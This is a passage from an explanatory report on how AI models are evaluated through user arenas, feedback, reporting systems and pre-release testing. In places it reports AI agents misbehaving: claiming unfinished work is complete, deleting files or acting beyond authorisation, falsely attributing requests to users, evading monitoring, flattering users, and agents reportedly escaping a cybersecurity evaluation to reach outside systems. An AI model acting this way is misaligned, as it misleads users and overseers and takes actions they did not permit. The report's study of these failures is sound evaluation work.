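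Confirmed success and praise vs. complaint can have a similar problem, because many users give no feedback. Suppose two models each complete 60 of 100 tasks. Half of the first model's users press a button whether or not the task succeeded, which gives 30 approvals and 20 disapprovals, a measured success rate of 60%. The second model delivers finished files, so most satisfied users download them and leave without pressing a button. It gets 20 approvals and 20 disapprovals, a measured success rate of 50%. The praise vs. complaint result also depends on how Arena treats tasks with neither praise nor complaints. Arena marks a task as a success if praise outnumbers complaints, but its description does not specify whether a task with neither counts as a failure or is excluded.

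Of the five original signals, only tool hallucination clearly avoids the problem, because any task can count as a success or a failure. But it covers only one kind of mistake, and an agent that rarely uses tools has fewer chances to make it.

### The November revision

On 18 November 2026, Arena revised the signals and their definitions and introduced the Agent Arena Index. The new leaderboards include separate indexes for office work, coding and chat, which should help buyers whose work differs from the overall mix. Scores are no longer given as percentage points above or below the average model. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for 22 November covers 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions, with scores of up to 1,487. These resemble the Bradley–Terry scores in Arena's voting rankings, but the leaderboard gives no formula for converting point differences into win rates.

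The coding index lists four signals: task completion, praise vs. complaint, steerability and bash reliability. It no longer includes tool hallucination. "Bash reliability" has replaced "bash recovery", which might mean that Arena now gives credit for avoiding errors as well as for fixing them. That would solve the problem for this signal only if sessions without a failed command counted as good results instead of being excluded. "Task completion" could likewise cover every task, or only those on which users press a button. Steerability is harder to fix, because a model can't respond to a correction that nobody makes. The leaderboard doesn't define the signals, so it isn't evidence that the revision solved the problem.

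The order of the models still depends heavily on which signal a buyer cares about.

| Model and setting | Coding index | Task completion | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index by 107 points, but on task completion it is 8 points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, which costs about a quarter as much. If the index is an average of the four signals, Fable's 158-point lead over Sonnet comes entirely from the other three, and two of those may still depend on errors or corrections. On this evidence, a buyer who mainly wants finished work would have little reason to pay for Fable, but it might be worth the price to someone who expects to correct the agent often, if the bias described above doesn't affect the steerability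 scores.

Fable's median task also took an hour, compared with 26.4 minutes for Opus. Some users may give up during an hour's wait, and those who stay may have more important tasks or more patience. If the people who leave don't press a button, their sessions could disappear from the results, a form of dropout after assignment. Counting every abandoned task as a failure would unfairly penalize a model when its user left for unrelated reasons, but Arena could publish the share of tasks that users abandon with each model.

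Comparisons between settings of the same model are also useful, because they come from the same platform over the same period. Raising GPT-6.1 Sol from medium to maximum adds 9 points, but increases the median cost from $0.80 to $2.13 and the median time from 6.5 to 20.8 minutes. Raising Claude Opus 5.5 from high to maximum adds 65 points and increases the cost from $4.71 to $8.60. The extra spending seems easier to justify for Opus, though neither point gain can be converted into a number of additional finished tasks.

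### The Arena Alignment Index

Users can approve work that isn't finished. If an agent claims to have tested a program when it hasn't, a user who believes it may press the approve button, which raises the model's score for confirmed success. By June, Arena had noticed that agents usually attempted every part of a multi-part request but sometimes presented incomplete work as complete instead of disclosing the gap. Arena called this "bluffing".

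On 8 October 2026, Arena launched a separate ranking for such failures, the Arena Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions. It measures three types of failure. An unauthorised action goes beyond what the user requested or permitted, such as deleting files. A false attribution attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts. For example, an agent might write "I removed the old tests, as you asked" when the user hadn't asked for that. In a deceptive completion, the agent claims that a task is complete when it isn't.

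The last definition doesn't require intent to deceive. It covers both an agent that misreads an error message and honestly reports success and one that skips the work and hides this. Counting both makes sense because the user has an unfinished task either way. But the two may need different remedies, and a high rate wouldn't show that a model was knowingly misleading people.

Arena listed GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models in its index, and found that alignment was improving from one generation to the next. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run. Arena announced the index with its $200 million funding round. It also sells evaluations to developers whose models it ranks, so outside checks of the index would be valuable.

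With 90,000 sessions divided evenly among 27 models, each model would have about 3,300. If a model failed in 2% of them, the 95% margin would be about half a percentage point either way. That would distinguish it from a model that fails in 3% of sessions, but not from one that fails in 2.5%. Sessions in which agents can do serious damage may also be uncommon, so a model's average could be based mostly on tasks with little at stake.

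A rate of around 2% is plausible for some of these failures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a separate study of 8,600 real programming sessions, found severe cases of agents misrepresenting success in about 2% of sessions, and severe attempts to evade monitoring in about as many. Some agents added code to a project's main version without authorisation, or falsely claimed that other agents had approved their work. The study covers only programming and counts severe cases, so it can't confirm Arena's results, but it suggests that these failures occur in a small share of sessions and still often enough to matter to anyone who uses agents every day.

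When failures are this rare, small errors in labelling can distort a ranking. Suppose the labelling process catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of the sessions without one. For a model that fails in 2% of sessions, the measured rate is

0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 1% ≈ 2.8%

and about a third of the flagged sessions contain no failure. A model that fails in 1% of sessions would have a measured rate of about 1.9%. The better model still ranks higher, but its advantage looks smaller than it is.

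The models' ranking can reverse if the labels are less accurate for one model than for another. A model that writes very brief reports, for instance, might leave out evidence that it did the work. If the process wrongly flagged 2% of the better model's sound sessions instead of 1%, its measured rate would rise to about 2.9%, and it would rank below a model that fails twice as often. An overall accuracy figure wouldn't reveal this, because the labels would still be right about 98% of the time for the better model. To find the problem, reviewers who don't know which model was involved would have to read a random sample of each model's flagged and unflagged sessions and estimate the two kinds of labelling error separately for each model.

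## Which failures users find and which developers find

Many serious failures are too rare to appear in a short test. If a failure occurs with probability p each time someone uses a model, the chance of seeing it at least once in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n uses go well. For example, a model might give a dangerous answer once in 10,000 uses. A developer that tries 1,000 ordinary prompts before release has a chance of

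1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

of seeing that answer, so the test will probably miss it.

After release, a million uses would produce about 100 dangerous answers, but the developer learns about them only if someone reports them. If users report 1% of cases, the chance of at least one report is about 63%. If the developer waits for three similar reports before investigating, the chance of an investigation is only 8%.

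Testers are more likely to find a rare failure if they can guess which kinds of prompt cause it. If a failure occurs on 1 in 10,000 ordinary prompts and the testers' prompts trigger it 100 times as often, each of their prompts has a 1% chance of triggering it, and 1,000 of them will almost certainly reveal it. The table repeats the calculation for other failure rates.

| How often the failure occurs | 1,000 ordinary prompts | 1,000 targeted prompts | A million uses, 1% of cases reported |
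|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 1% |

Users find more of a model's rare failures as it becomes more popular. If 1% of failures are reported, a failure that happens once in a million uses would happen about 1,000 times in a billion uses and produce about ten reports. But about 100 people would experience the failure for every report the developer receives.

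The figures for targeted prompts depend on testers guessing correctly where the model fails. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is in Swahili and a model fails on one in ten of those, so the overall failure rate is again 1 in 10,000. A tester who writes 50 Swahili prompts has a 99.5% chance of finding the failure, but a team that tests only in English won't find it however many prompts it writes.

### Testing by expected use and testing for faults

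Software engineers were debating this choice long before chatbots. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compared two approaches by how reliable a program is once programmers have fixed every failure the tests reveal. In operational testing, testers draw inputs in the same proportions as in real use. In debug testing, they look for inputs they expect to cause failures.

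For a program with one fault, the answer is simple. If the fault causes a failure in a share q of ordinary uses, and each debug test has a chance d of triggering it, the expected failure rate after T tests is

q(1 − d)^T

with debug testing and q(1 − q)^T with operational testing. Debug testing is better whenever d is greater than q. If a targeted test costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, it has to be roughly ten times as likely to trigger the failure to be worth the money.

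The choice is harder when a program has several faults. In one of their examples, a program fails in 1.5% of uses. One large fault accounts for 1 percentage point, and five small faults for 0.1 points each. The aim is to get the failure rate down to 1% or less with six tests. The debug testers run one test for each fault, with only a 1% chance of finding the large one but a much better chance of finding each small one.

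| Six tests | Chance of finding any fault | Chance of reaching the target | Average failure rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 8.7% | 5.8% | 1.44% |
| Debug, small faults always found | 100% | 100% | 0.10% |
| Debug, each small fault found 70% of the time | 99.8% | 17.6% | 1.14% |
| Debug, each small fault found 50% of the time | 96.9% | 4.1% | 1.24% |

In the last row, the debug testers almost always find something to fix. Compared with testers who use ordinary inputs, they leave a lower failure rate on average but are less likely to reach the target. Frankl and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, and six tests are very few, but it shows that finding many faults is weak evidence that a product has become reliable.

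Only operational testing directly estimates how reliable a product is in use. If 1,000 ordinary prompts produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. The true rate could still be nearly 30 in 10,000. Targeted prompts can't provide such an estimate, because their failure rate depends on how good the testers are at choosing prompts that cause failures.

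Frankl and colleagues made two assumptions that matter for AI models. They judged a fault only by how often it causes failures, not by how much harm it does, which understates the value of looking for rare but disastrous failures. They also assumed that testers notice every failure they trigger.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning its responses put pleasing users ahead of honesty or the users' interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company missed the problem.

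The update combined several changes, including fresher data and a new training signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which rewards answers that users rate well. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which users give before they know how the advice will turn out.

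OpenAI then tested the combined update. Its offline tests, which score a model on stored prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. Its safety tests focused mostly on malicious users, not on whether the model was too agreeable with ordinary ones.

Experienced employees also spent time talking to the model, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but hadn't explicitly made it part of this hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

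Finally, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of ChatGPT users in an A/B test. It examined their ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they used the product. The results suggested that these users liked the new version. OpenAI weighed these results against the unease of a few expert testers and decided to release the update.

The release began on 24 April and finished the next day, and complaints soon appeared online. According to Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, users reported that the model had encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. Others found that it had become worse at quantitative tasks, and some invented extreme prompts to see what it would agree with.

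By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

ChatGPT users' average ratings had therefore favoured the update, even though their complaints exposed its fault. OpenAI hasn't published the ratings, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Out of 10,000 people, 6,000 approve of the old version's answers and 6,300 approve of the new version's, which are more flattering. The new version encourages 50 people to do something dangerous. Even if all 50 disapprove, it still leads by 300 approvals. If they like the advice, its lead grows.

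A small test may also miss rare but serious harms. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If an update harmed one user in 100,000, a test on 10,000 people would have about a 10% chance of including anyone affected, but a full release would affect about 5,000. When users complain by posting a conversation, developers can also see what the model did wrong, which a thumbs-down doesn't show.

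OpenAI's A/B test compared two versions of one model. Votes comparing different developers' models have the same weakness, because voters can prefer an answer that flatters them.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers' impressions. That seems sensible after this episode, but OpenAI didn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, so it is hard to know how many good updates the new policy would delay.

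### Audits by everyday users

For years before the GPT-4o episode, users had been finding faults that companies missed. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects 15 cases involving systems such as search engines, translation tools and credit cards. It also describes a team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software. The team learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

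The best-known case began in September 2020, when a Twitter user posted an image of himself and a Black colleague. Twitter's software cropped the preview to show only the user, who was white. He swapped the two men's positions and got the same result. Other users tried a long image with Barack Obama at one end and Mitch McConnell, a white senator, at the other. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that McConnell's red tie might explain the result, so users swapped it with Obama's blue one, and the preview still showed McConnell.

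These users ran simple experiments, changing one feature of an image at a time. Twitter had tested the cropping software for bias before using it, but users posted images in ways the company hadn't anticipated. Twitter stopped using it in May 2021.

Public attention is a poor guide to which complaints are right, as two of the other cases show. Small businesses accused the review site Yelp of hiding favourable reviews of companies that refused to buy advertising. The accusation led to hundreds of lawsuits, but nobody proved it. Users of Booking.com noticed that a hotel's score couldn't fall below 2.5 out of 10, even if a guest chose the lowest mark in every category. They were right, but their discovery received little publicity. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum score to 1.

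Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, studied 17,984 tweets about four such cases, including Twitter's cropping software. They concluded that spreading the news and expressing outrage seemed to matter more for getting a response than forming and testing hypotheses. At least three of the four cases led to some change. But the researchers deliberately chose highly visible cases, and Shen and colleagues started from well-known ones, so neither study can show how many accurate complaints companies ignored.

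Some companies have recruited users to look for faults. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2023), Deng, Shen and colleagues interviewed 12 people from nine technology companies who had tried this. Ten of them had also tested products within their own teams, and found that small groups of colleagues had blind spots. One team represented its customers with fictional profiles, then realised that the profiles reflected its own assumptions. Another employee brought in native speakers because nobody on the product team knew the language.

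A company that recruits users has to find people with relevant experience and give them enough guidance to be useful without steering them towards what it already expects. It also has to combine their judgements carefully. For example, 100 people might review a translation containing a phrase that is insulting in one dialect. If only ten of them speak the dialect and nine of those ten object, a majority vote would still approve the translation, even though nearly everyone who could recognise the insult objected.

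The interviewees also described obstacles within their companies, including worries about bad publicity, privacy and legal risk. But users' own words could persuade managers who had ignored statistics. All 12 interviewees had chosen to involve users in testing, so the interviews don't show how common the practice is.

### From complaints to organised reports

Users discovered GPT-4o's sycophancy without a formal reporting system, but Dai and colleagues argue that this was partly luck. The fault affected many people at once, and examples were easy to turn into funny or alarming posts. Posts about a fault that affects only a few people, or takes weeks to appear, are less likely to spread.

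Dai and colleagues compare the Twitter reaction to the April update with Reddit discussions from about the same time, in which people described severe mental health crises that appeared to involve ChatGPT and "spiritual delusions". Many of these cases had lasted for weeks, so the April update couldn't fully explain them. As of June 2025, OpenAI hadn't published a post explicitly addressing the problem. Dai and colleagues suggest this may be partly because Reddit presents individual stories, while likes and reposts on Twitter made it obvious that many people had noticed the same fault. They also acknowledge that the delusions were probably harder to fix than a problem OpenAI could solve by restoring an old version.

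Under a proposed system called aggregated individual reporting, people affected by a particular AI system would report specific experiences. The organisation running the scheme, which could be the developer, a deploying organisation or an outside body, would look for patterns over time and act when it found one. For instance, a hospital might discover from its staff's reports that an AI scribe often makes mistakes in visits about pregnancy complications. It could then warn the relevant doctors and send the evidence to the developer.

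This proposal is modeled on VAERS, the US system for reporting possible side effects of vaccines. A single report doesn't prove that a vaccine caused an illness, so officials look for illnesses that appear more often than expected. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the risk of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start could have revealed this sooner. They knew of no mainstream public reporting system for AI that met their definition.

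Organisations need to be careful when they use reports to compare models. Model A might receive 50 reports from ten million uses, while model B receives ten reports from one million. A has more reports in total, but B has twice as many per use:

A: 50/10 = 5 reports per million uses

B: 10/1 = 10 reports per million uses

Even a comparison of reported failures per use could be wrong if users of one model report failures more readily. Suppose model A gets 5 reports per million uses and model B gets 10. If A's users report 2% of failures and B's users report 5%, A fails 250 times per million uses and B fails 200 times. To estimate the reporting rates, an organisation would have to check a random sample of conversations for failures that nobody reported.

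In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel focus more on independent researchers. They propose a standard form that records the system, the time, the flaw and how to reproduce it. For faulty answers, the report should also estimate how often relevant prompts produce them. That would make reports more useful for comparing models, because a developer could run the same prompts on another model.

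Their proposal would also legally protect researchers who act in good faith, since terms of service that forbid automated data collection may discourage them from testing. Developers could also pay for reports of flaws beyond ordinary security problems. A coordination centre would pass each report to every affected organisation, because similar models often share a flaw and many products may use the same model. The centre would delay publishing sensitive flaws to give developers time to fix them.

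Both proposals depend on someone noticing a problem and reporting it. They could increase the number of useful reports, but neither includes trial results showing by how much.

### OpenAI's search for unhappy users

Developers can look for failures in users' conversations without waiting for users to report them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI tested on past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. AI judges first look for conversations in which the user becomes more upset, frustrated or discouraged. They then assess whether something ChatGPT did might have caused this, and group similar problems together.

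Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one example, a user waited for hours because ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background and deliver results later, which it couldn't do. In another, a user made an ambiguous request for a program to delete selected data from a spreadsheet. ChatGPT wrote a program that deleted entire rows without asking for confirmation or making a backup. The error became obvious only when the user ran the program and complained.

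The judges also found problems that users didn't seem to have noticed. This method can therefore reveal faults that users miss, but only if something in the conversation draws the judges' attention.

Doubling the chance of finding a violation makes the search more efficient, but it can still leave most violations undiscovered. Sheahan doesn't report the underlying rates, so the following figures are invented. Out of 100,000 conversations, 5,000 show a worsening mood, and 2% of these contain a violation, compared with 1% of the other 95,000. The judges would find at most 100 violations in the first group and miss the 950 in the second, so the search would find less than a tenth of the total.

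OpenAI also used the method to compare models. The judges found that GPT-5's problems were more likely than GPT-4o's to concern tone, but that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements. They also found that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5 and was more honest and accurate. These findings matched public feedback and OpenAI's other tests, which is encouraging but only indirect evidence that the method can discover unknown differences. People may also have used the models for different tasks, which could explain some of the differences in the conversations.

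In a separate test, human experts labelled a set of problematic and harmless conversations. More capable AI judges found more of the real problems while avoiding false alarms, and their severity estimates were closer to the experts'. GPT-5 did better than o3, which did better than o1. OpenAI developed both the judges and the models they evaluated, so a repeat of the test by outsiders would be useful.

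### Failures that users don't report

Users can't report a failure they don't notice. Someone who asks about a legal deadline may not discover that the answer was wrong until it's too late, and even then may not connect the problem with the model. Users may also not notice when an agent's output describes checks that were never run, which is one of the failures the Arena Alignment Index is meant to count. Missing warnings are harder to notice than false ones, because a nurse using a tool such as Epic's sepsis model sees every false alarm but gets no alert when the tool overlooks a patient.

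Other failures please the user. Someone who wants to hear that a risky plan is brilliant has little reason to complain when a model agrees. Their mood may even improve, so OpenAI's search for unhappy users could miss the conversation. GPT-4o's flattery became a scandal partly because it was obvious. A model that flattered people more subtly might have received equally good ratings and fewer complaints.

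A failure may also harm someone other than the user. Sheahan describes a conversation in which ChatGPT repeatedly helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry. The judges found it because the user became anxious about whether she would reply. If he had been happy with the result, the method might have missed it. The girl could hardly have reported the AI model, because she didn't know he was using it. Dai and colleagues suggest that some reporting systems should accept reports from friends, relatives and other affected people as well as users.

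Low visibility can cancel out the advantage of having many users. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 uses, one affected user in 1,000 notices it, and one in ten of those reports it, the expected number of reports per use is

0.0001 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.00000001

That is one report for every 100 million uses, by which time about 10,000 people have experienced the failure. A tester who knows the right answer, or can check what an agent did, may recognise the failure the first time it occurs.

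### What developers can test before release

Developers can find a failure in testing before it harms customers. They can also try inputs that no responsible organisation would want the public to try, such as requests for help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. OpenAI tests its most advanced models for such dangers and invites outside specialists to attack the models.

These tests can cause harm too if the developer doesn't contain them properly. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation, compromised outside accounts and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

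Developers can also record every command an agent runs and compare the record with the agent's account of its work. A user who sees only a finished document and a confident summary may not realise that the agent opened files it had no permission to use.

In September 2026, such testing led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking for further instructions. The model had also become better at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends.

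Users might have liked this model because they would have seen more finished work without necessarily seeing the unauthorised steps behind it. An A/B test that measured only satisfaction could have favoured it, as OpenAI's test favoured GPT-4o. The internal tests targeted the behaviour that users were least able to check.

Outsiders have less evidence than OpenAI had. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* notes that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but that the original *Wall Street Journal* report didn't name the evaluations. Without the tests and their results, outsiders can't judge how large the difference was or run the same comparison on another developer's model.

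Developers can also repeat a test under controlled conditions, which makes users' reports more valuable. If someone reports a dangerous answer, the developer can run the same prompt 200 times each on the current and previous versions. If the current version gives the dangerous answer 12 times and the previous one twice, the rates are 6% and 1%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.4 to 8.6 percentage points, so the current version is probably worse on that prompt. To estimate how many people are at risk, the developer also has to know how often users ask such questions.

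## How the choice of tasks shifts the result

When users bring their own tasks to a comparison, they may leave out tasks that would change which model wins, and the organiser seldom knows which ones are missing. A developer that runs one prompt 200 times, by contrast, knows which task it has tested.

### The size of the bias

Let τ (the Greek letter tau) be the result on one task, such as 1 if model A wins and 0 if model B wins. Let s be the chance that the task enters the trial. E[ ] stands for an average over the whole target task mix, so E[τ] is the result the organiser wants to know. Tasks with a high s turn up in the pool more often and therefore count for more. In a large pool, the average result is

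E[sτ]/E[s]

The covariance of s and τ is positive if the tasks most likely to enter are also the ones that suit A, and negative if they suit B. By definition,

Cov(s, τ) = E[sτ] − E[s] × E[τ]

Solving this for E[sτ] and dividing by E[s] gives

average in the pool = E[τ] + Cov(s, τ)/E[s]

The last term is the task-selection bias.

The firm with 50 routine and 50 hard tasks shows how much damage it can do. Suppose A wins 55% of the routine tasks and 35% of the hard ones. Over the whole month A wins 45%, so B is the better choice. But staff submit all 50 routine tasks and only 10 of the hard ones. The chance of entry is 1 for a routine task and 0.2 for a hard one, or 0.6 on average, and

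E[sτ] = ½ × 1 × 0.55 + ½ × 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.31

Cov(s, τ) = 0.31 − 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.04

bias = 0.04/0.6 ≈ 0.067

Model A therefore wins 51.7% of the tasks in the trial, and the firm picks the wrong model. This happens whenever staff submit all the routine tasks and fewer than 17 of the hard ones.

A bigger trial wouldn't remove the bias. If the firm had 100,000 tasks and staff submitted them in the same proportions, A would still win 51.7%, with a margin of error of only 0.4 points. A much smaller trial could be unbiased if every task had the same chance of entering. With s at 20% for every task, the covariance would be zero and A would win 45% on average.

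Leaving out hard tasks can raise both models' scores without favouring either one. Suppose model A completes 85% of routine tasks and 55% of hard ones, while model B completes 80% and 50%. On the full month's work, A leads by 70% to 65%. On the 60 tasks that staff submitted, it leads by 80% to 75%. Both scores are 10 points too high, but A's 5-point lead is correct. The choice of tasks biases the comparison only if the gap between the models varies from task to task and tasks with an unusually large or small gap are more or less likely to be included.

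### Four routes to a biased comparison

Users may leave some tasks out of a trial. A lawyer might withhold a confidential contract, or an analyst might not bother to submit a task she expects both models to fail. In trials that compare work with AI to work without it, users may also hold back tasks they would hate to do unaided, as some of METR's programmers did.

The trial may also attract an unusual mix of users and prompts, even if nobody withholds anything. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes that LMArena collected between April and July 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI. If a model won 60% of votes on those prompts and 45% on everything else, it would win 49.5% overall and narrowly lose. It would win 54% at a company where programming and AI made up 60% of the work, and 45% at a company that did neither.

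The prompts unrelated to work included more than 1,000 that were only a greeting, such as "hi there", and 205 that asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a popular trick question for models. Users picked a winner in 79% of the contests over greetings, although the answers were often almost identical. Jung and colleagues suspect that many of these choices were arbitrary. Arbitrary votes pull a model's win rate towards 50%, while a repeated puzzle favours any model that happens to get it right.

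Users can also bias a comparison by choosing the model for each task. Suppose a strong model succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while a weak model succeeds on 85% and 40%. Users know which is which, so 80% of the strong model's tasks are hard, compared with 10% of the weak model's. Their success rates are

strong: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%

weak: 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 40% = 80.5%

The weak model appears to be 14.5 points better, though it is worse at both kinds of task. If each model received equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the strong one would lead 75% to 62.5%. Anyone comparing models from a product's usage records can easily make this mistake if customers picked which model to use.

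Finally, one of two equally good models can look better if users abandon tasks after they are assigned. Suppose two models each receive 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and each would complete 90% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones. One model is slow, and its users give up on half of the hard tasks before it finishes. If the organiser leaves those tasks out, the slow model completes 115 of 150, or 77%, while the fast one completes 140 of 200, or 70%. The slow model scores higher because only a third of its counted tasks are hard, compared with half of the fast model's.

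Random assignment and blinding each deal with only part of this.

| Source of bias | Random assignment | Blinding |
|---|---|---|
| Users withhold tasks | Makes the comparison fair for submitted tasks only | Stops users from withholding tasks because of a model's name, but not for other reasons |
| Unusual users or prompts | No effect | No effect |
| Users choose the model for each task | Prevents it, if users can't override the assignment | Prevents it, if users can't recognise the models |
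| Dropout after assignment | No effect | Removes reputation as a reason to leave, but not slow or poor answers |

Giving every task to both models also prevents users from choosing which model gets which task. If a user abandons a task, it drops out of the comparison for both models, so the remaining tasks don't unfairly favor either one. But the remaining tasks may no longer represent the work, and users may abandon more tasks when both models are slow than when both are fast.

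### Copilot Arena

These biases matter for comparisons between models only if the models are good at different things. A study of programmers offers some evidence that they are. For *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an arena into Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. As a programmer types, two unnamed models each suggest how the code might continue, with one suggestion shown above the other. The programmer votes by accepting the upper one with Tab or the lower one with Shift+Tab, or can ignore both and keep typing. In three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

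Chi and colleagues used rank correlation to compare their ranking with others. It is 1 if two lists have the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if their orders are reversed. The correlation was 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's programming ranking and 0.48 with its general ranking. It was between −0.15 and 0.10 with three programming benchmarks (LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench).

Copilot Arena's tasks differed from those in Chatbot Arena and many benchmarks. In Copilot Arena, every suggestion had to fit into existing code, and most had to fill a gap with code on both sides. Only 40% of Chatbot Arena's programming prompts included any code, and 2.6% were requests to fill a gap. Many benchmarks draw on coding competitions, but problems of that kind made up 18% of Copilot Arena's data.

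Chi and colleagues split their own votes by kind of work to see whether the task affected the results. This is better evidence than comparing their ranking with another, because the interface and voting method stay the same. They counted how many of the 45 pairs of models had a win rate that differed by more than 16.6 percentage points between two kinds of work.

| Votes compared | Pairs with a large change |
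|---|---|
| Website and server work against algorithm problems | 14 of 45 |
| Long files against short files | 8 of 45 |
| Filling a gap against continuing the code | 7 of 45 |
| Other programming languages against Python | 3 of 45 |

Llama 3.1 405B did much worse on website and server work against four of its nine rivals and much better against one, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better against four. File length also mattered. Valerie Chen, one of the researchers, explains in Carnegie Mellon University's *Copilot Arena Helps Rank Real-World LLM Coding Abilities* that programmers may keep everything in one big file, and that models like DeepSeek handle this better than smaller ones such as Qwen.

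Some of these changes must be due to chance. If every pair of models had received the same number of votes, each would have had about 258 in total and about 46 on algorithm problems. With 46 votes on each kind of work, chance would produce a change of more than 16.6 points in about five of the 45 pairs. The 14 changes between kinds of task therefore probably include some real differences, but the three between programming languages could all be due to chance. People who build websites may also have different tastes from people who write algorithms, so even this comparison doesn't completely separate the effect of the task from the effect of the user.

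It is harder to tell how much of the disagreement with other rankings comes from the tasks. With ten models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so even 0.62 is weak evidence of agreement. The published scores were also very close. They imply that the top model would beat the bottom one only 55.5% of the time, and that any of the middle five would beat another less than 51% of the time. A small change in the votes could reorder those five, which would affect the correlation as much as the same reordering of five very different models.

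The interface may have made the models look more alike than they were. Programmers chose the upper suggestion 86% of the time. Copilot Arena put the suggestions in random order, so this didn't favour any model, but it pulled every win rate towards 50%. For instance, suppose 72% of votes always went to the upper suggestion and the other 28% reflected a real choice. A model that won 70% of the real choices would win only

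0.72 × 50% + 0.28 × 70% = 55.6%

of all votes. Programmers took a median of six seconds to accept the upper suggestion, which Chi and colleagues consider too long for an automatic keystroke. But some may have accepted the first suggestion that was good enough without reading the second carefully.

Speed affected which comparisons produced a vote. Unlike Windsurf, Copilot Arena waited until both suggestions were ready, and the longer the slower model took, the less likely programmers were to accept either one. Chi and colleagues responded by pairing fast models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. Adjusting the scores for speed and length barely changed the broad groups of stronger and weaker models, but the adjustment could use only the votes people had cast, so it couldn't account for the comparisons they had skipped.

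The ranking may also have depended on how the software prompted the models and processed their output. Many chat models were bad at filling gaps in code until Chi and colleagues changed the instructions and trimmed the output. On a separate test, these changes raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 56.1% to 73% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7.4% to 49%.

Finally, benchmarks run code to see whether it works, while arenas record what people prefer. Copilot Arena's results were closer to Chatbot Arena's than to the benchmarks', even though the two arenas had very different tasks. If that pattern isn't due to chance, the method of judging probably explains part of the gap between Copilot Arena and the benchmarks.

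### Computer Agent Arena

A second case is Wang, Wang and colleagues' *Computer Agent Arena* (2026), which compares agents that operate a computer. A user chooses files and programs for a virtual computer and writes a task, such as uploading a CV to a messaging channel. Two unnamed agents attempt the task on identical machines by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The user then watches recordings of both, picks the better agent and marks whether each one succeeded. The ranking includes 12 agents and uses 2,201 votes from 1,058 people.

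Wang and colleagues compared the ranking with OSWorld, a benchmark of prewritten desktop tasks in which a program checks whether the agent reached the right final state. Five agents appeared in both.

| Agent | Arena score | Order in the arena | Order on OSWorld |
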